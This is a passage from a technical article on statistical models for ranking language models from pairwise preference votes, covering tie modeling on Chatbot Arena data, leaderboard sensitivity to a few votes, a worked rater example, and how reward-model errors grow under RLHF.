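| Rater | $d'$ | $\tau$ | Prefer A | Tie | Prefer B | B's share of decided votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 0.5 | 14% | 22% | 64% | 82% |
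| Twice as noisy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 30% | 13% | 57% | 66% |
| Twice as cautious | 1 | 1 | 8% | 42% | 50% | 86% |

The noisy rater declares the fewest ties, and the cautious rater picks B least often. If a project scored raters by how often they chose the better answer and counted ties as failures, it would rank the cautious rater last, even though that rater's votes are the most accurate when ties are excluded.

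## Choosing between models on leaderboard and preference data

A better fit to the training votes is a poor reason to keep an extra term in a model. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, where they fitted 30 models to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models. About 20% of the votes were ties.

### Thirty models for the Arena votes

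The 30 models are versions of Bradley–Terry, Rao–Kupper and Davidson, with up to two additions. One gives each pair of language models its own tie threshold $\eta_{ij}$. Voters had compared 3,455 pairs, so the team built the thresholds from $k$ numbers per language model instead of estimating each one freely:

$$\eta_{ij} = g_i \cdot \phi_j + g_j \cdot \phi_i$$

The fit estimates the list of numbers $g_i$, while the list $\phi_i$ is fixed in advance from cosine functions of model $i$'s index.

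The other addition lets performances be correlated, as Thurstone's general law does. It replaces the score gap with

$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_i - s_j}{\sqrt{v_{ij}}}, \qquad v_{ij} = d_i + d_j + \lVert \lambda_i - \lambda_j \rVert^2$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the variance of the difference between the two performances. Two models with similar $\lambda$ tend to do well and badly together, so a given score gap between them produces a more one-sided record.

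The table shows six of the Rao–Kupper versions. The "penalised" column is the published training loss plus Akaike's penalty, which is the number of parameters divided by the number of votes. This sum roughly predicts the log loss on new votes. The last two columns come from a random tenth of the data that the team held out.

| Tie thresholds | Correlated | Parameters | Training log loss | Penalised | Test error, in votes | Test KL divergence |
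|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | No | 130 | 1.0095 | 1.0096 | 52.8 | 0.0316 |
| $k = 1$ | No | 258 | 1.0106 | 1.0108 | 57.0 | 0.0331 |
| $k = 10$ | No | 1,419 | 1.0055 | 1.0065 | 32.7 | 0.0317 |
| $k = 20$ | No | 2,709 | 1.0050 | 1.0070 | 53.0 | 0.0414 |
| One for all pairs | Yes | 646 | 1.0089 | 1.0094 | 52.6 | 0.0331 |
| $k = 10$ | Yes | 1,935 | 1.0049 | 1.0063 | 32.0 | 0.0325 |

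Giving each model ten tie parameters improved prediction on two of the three measures. Using twenty fitted the training votes better but predicted worse, the usual sign of overfitting. Allowing performances to be correlated added very little.

The version with $k = 1$ fits worse than a single threshold despite having twice as many parameters, so the two can't be nested. The fixed list $\phi$ probably causes the worse fit. With $k = 1$, its values fall from their largest for the first-numbered language model to almost zero for the last. This pushes the threshold for two late-numbered models towards zero, so the version predicts almost no ties between them. Renumbering the language models would change the fit, which is awkward for a ranking method.

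The two test measures rank the models differently because they weight the pairs differently. The error in votes depends mostly on pairs that voters compared thousands of times, while the KL divergence counts every pair equally. Across all the tie models, the error was lowest for a Davidson model with $k = 10$ and correlated performances, and the divergence was lowest for a Davidson model with $k = 1$ and no correlations. Held-out log loss, which the team did not report, would weight every vote equally.

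Ameli and colleagues say their tie model cuts errors in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude. On the training data, though, the typical error in a pair's tie count fell from 103.5 votes to 16.8, a factor of six. The larger reduction seems to be for each model's overall tie rate, and a fit with 20 tie parameters per model can match that rate almost automatically.

The 30 rankings were nearly identical. The lowest Kendall correlation between any two was 0.96, so no two rankings ordered more than 2% of pairs differently, and the differences were mostly among weaker models. The correlated versions changed the ranking more than the tie versions did but improved prediction less.

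Which method looks best can also depend on the measure. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared Elo, Glicko, Bradley–Terry and a Markov chain method on 245,000 Arena votes. Elo predicted held-out winners best, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.90 against 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. But Bradley–Terry kept 77% of the three-model orderings implied by majority votes, against 68% for Elo. On a smaller dataset in which every model had been compared about equally often, the four methods predicted almost equally well.

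### Two votes that decide first place

A leaderboard's top place can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the leader. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the rankings to confirm the change. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.0035%) changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another.

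In both votes, a GPT-4 model lost to a far weaker one. Such upsets have the most influence because a vote pulls on a score in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results. That difference is 0.95 when a 95% favourite loses and 0.5 when a model loses to an equal.

The main reason for the swap, however, is that the two leaders were almost exactly level. The leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials when the team removed a random 1% of votes, and in 97 when it removed 0.1%. Removing a random fraction $f$ of the votes shifts an estimated gap by roughly $\sqrt{f}$ standard errors, so these rates imply a gap of only 0.06 or 0.07 standard errors. A gap usually has to be about 2 standard errors to count as significant.

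Margins also explain the other results. Deleting every vote involving the second-placed model raised the number of removals needed to change the leader from 2 to 38. On MT-Bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully chosen questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The problem also occurs outside language models. In the NBA data, removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team.

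Even with a richer likelihood, the order of two competitors with nearly equal scores will depend on a few votes, because any model with one score per competitor must still put them in some order. A model that allows for guessing does reduce the influence of upsets. If raters guess 10% of the time, the influence of a loss by a 95% favourite falls from 0.95 to 0.45. Huang, Shen and their co-authors tested only versions of Bradley–Terry, so the conclusion about richer likelihoods rests on arithmetic, not on an experiment.

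Reporting the top two models as tied avoids most of the problem. But when the team ranked models by whether their bootstrap intervals overlapped, removing 29 votes still changed which models were in first place. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found similar fragility when they added or reversed votes. Reversing three votes changed the Arena leader. Changes that exceeded the confidence intervals took about 13 times as many votes on average.

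### Deciding whether a term earns its place

Before fitting a new term, an analyst should check that the comparisons identify it. Ameli and colleagues describe a general test using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood curves around the fitted values. If the likelihood is flat in some direction, the data cannot determine that combination of parameters. In their model, multiplying every score by 2 and every variance by 4 changes no prediction, so they had to fix the total variance. A prior would hide this flatness, so the test should use the likelihood alone.

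How a platform chooses its pairs also matters. Fang and colleagues point out that standard theory assumes the choice of items to compare does not depend on their strengths. Platforms that send more traffic to promising new models may break that assumption.

The next step is to split the data by prompt, because verdicts on the same two answers are correlated. A random split of ten such verdicts might put nine in the training data and one in the test data. A flexible model would then predict the tenth well because it had been fitted to the other nine. If the model will be used on new raters or later votes, the test data should contain those too.

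The analyst then compares nested models, in which the smaller model is the larger one with a term set to zero. Fang and colleagues' general formula makes this easy by adding a weighted sum of recorded features to the score gap. Home advantage is one special case. Both models must predict the same outcomes for their losses to be comparable. Ameli and colleagues' Bradley–Terry fits have log losses near 0.65, and their tie models have higher losses, near 1.01, only because they also have to predict ties. The analyst should report the difference in held-out loss with a standard error based on how much that difference varies between prompts.

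Residuals, the differences between observed and predicted results, show where a model fails when they are averaged over one pair, display order or rater at a time. Huang and colleagues, who developed the prompt-perturbation method, checked Bradley–Terry fits to GPT-5's verdicts in eight categories of MT-Bench questions. They looked at overall misfit, the largest residual for any pair, the cyclic part and held-out loss. Two categories failed at least two checks, and two more failed one. After the team discarded the sets of verdicts with the most cycles, no category failed more than one check. This improvement is weak evidence for the Bradley–Terry model, because discarding verdicts that contradict a ranking makes the rest easier to rank.

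Finally, the analyst can simulate many datasets from the fitted model and check whether the real dataset looks typical of them. The check can use any feature of the data, such as the tie rate on lopsided pairs or how often each rater chose the first answer. The model with the lowest log loss can still fail this check, because its score only means that it predicts better than the other candidates.

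### A worked example with order, ties and rater identity

Suppose two raters compare three language models, A, B and C. Each comparison uses a new prompt, so splitting the data by prompt is the same as splitting it by vote. Each rater judges every pair 100 times in each order, for 1,200 verdicts in all. The counts are invented, and those for B against C are the same as those for A against B to keep the table short.

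| Rater | Pair | Stronger model shown | Stronger wins | Tie | Weaker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B (same for B–C) | First | 50 | 31 | 19 |
| 1 | A–B (same for B–C) | Second | 50 | 31 | 19 |
| 1 | A–C | First | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| 1 | A–C | Second | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| 2 | A–B (same for B–C) | First | 78 | 18 | 4 |
| 2 | A–B (same for B–C) | Second | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| 2 | A–C | First | 86 | 12 | 2 |
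| 2 | A–C | Second | 33 | 34 | 33 |

Both raters saw every pair in both orders, so the data identify an order effect for each of them.

The next table gives maximum-likelihood fits, all using Davidson's formula. The "gap" is the difference in log-odds between A and B, which equals the difference between B and C. The last column estimates the held-out loss by adding Akaike's penalty to the training loss.

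| Model | Gap | Order effect | Tie parameter | Training log loss | Estimated held-out log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties as half-wins | 1.09 | – | 2 (implied) | 1.070 | 1.072 |
| Fitted tie parameter | 0.77 | – | 0.82 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| Ties, rater sensitivities | 0.93 / 0.63 | – | 0.83 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| Ties, one order effect | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.943 | 0.947 |
| Ties, an order effect per rater | 0.99 | 0 / 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.886 | 0.890 |
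| The same, with rater sensitivities | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0 / 1.95 | 1.00 | 0.886 | 0.891 |

Counting ties as half-wins implies that 44% of these comparisons should be tied, but only 26% are. Fitting the tie parameter fixes this and lowers the estimated loss by 0.075, the largest single improvement in the table.

With ties fitted, the residuals by pair look fine, but the residuals by order do not. Counting a tie as half a point, the stronger of two neighbouring models takes 63% of the points overall, as the fitted model predicts. It takes 76% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, but the fitted model predicts 63% for both. With 400 verdicts in each order, each 13-point error is about six standard errors.

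Rater 2 is just as good as rater 1 at telling the models apart, but often picks whichever answer comes first. If the analysis leaves out order effects, rater 2 appears to be only two thirds as sensitive as rater 1, and a likelihood-ratio test strongly supports the difference ($p \approx 0.006$). Once each rater has an order effect, the two sensitivities are nearly equal, and the extra sensitivity parameter slightly raises the estimated loss. The value of a term depends on which other terms are included, so each one should be tested again after the others are added.

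A model with one order effect for both raters removes the residuals by order but fits neither rater. It predicts that the first answer gets 62% of the points from each, but the first answer actually gets 50% from rater 1 and 74.5% from rater 2. In datasets simulated from this fit, the two raters' figures would rarely differ by more than 4 percentage points, so the observed difference of 24.5 percentage points rules the model out. Giving each rater a separate order effect lowers the estimated loss by another 0.057.

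All six models rank A above B and B above C. Because the presentation orders are balanced, the added terms change only the sizes of the gaps. The final gap of 0.99 is 28% larger than the gap from the model with only a fitted tie parameter.

### Better predictions and better-trained models

Most of the improvement in that example comes from describing rater 2's habits, but a developer training a language model would use only the scores. Here the richer model changes only the scale of those scores. In RLHF, the developer could get the same effect by lowering $\beta$ by 22%.

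Conversely, an error that hardly affects held-out loss can do great damage in training. Suppose one response in a thousand contains some superficial feature, and the reward model scores those responses 5 points too high. Only about 0.2% of held-out pairs contain one, so if the responses are otherwise equal in quality, the average log loss rises by less than 0.004. But RLHF multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the share of such responses in the model's output would grow from 0.1% to 13% with $\beta = 1$, and to 96% with $\beta = 0.5$.

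Held-out loss measures a reward model's errors on the kinds of responses that raters have already compared. Training moves the language model towards whatever responses the reward model scores highest, and these may be of a different kind. A reward model that predicts votes better can even make this problem worse, for instance if it improved by learning that raters prefer long answers.

In two experiments described earlier, SoliReward's with tied pairs and the one with the cyclic reward model GPM, higher reward-model accuracy did not correspond to better training results. But accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the reward gaps, so these experiments don't show how well held-out log loss would have predicted the results.

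A developer who wants to know whether a term improves training therefore has to train one model with it and one without it. Both models should end up equally far from the reference model, because a difference in distance could explain the result. New raters should then compare the two models' answers in both orders, and the developer should record the length of each answer.
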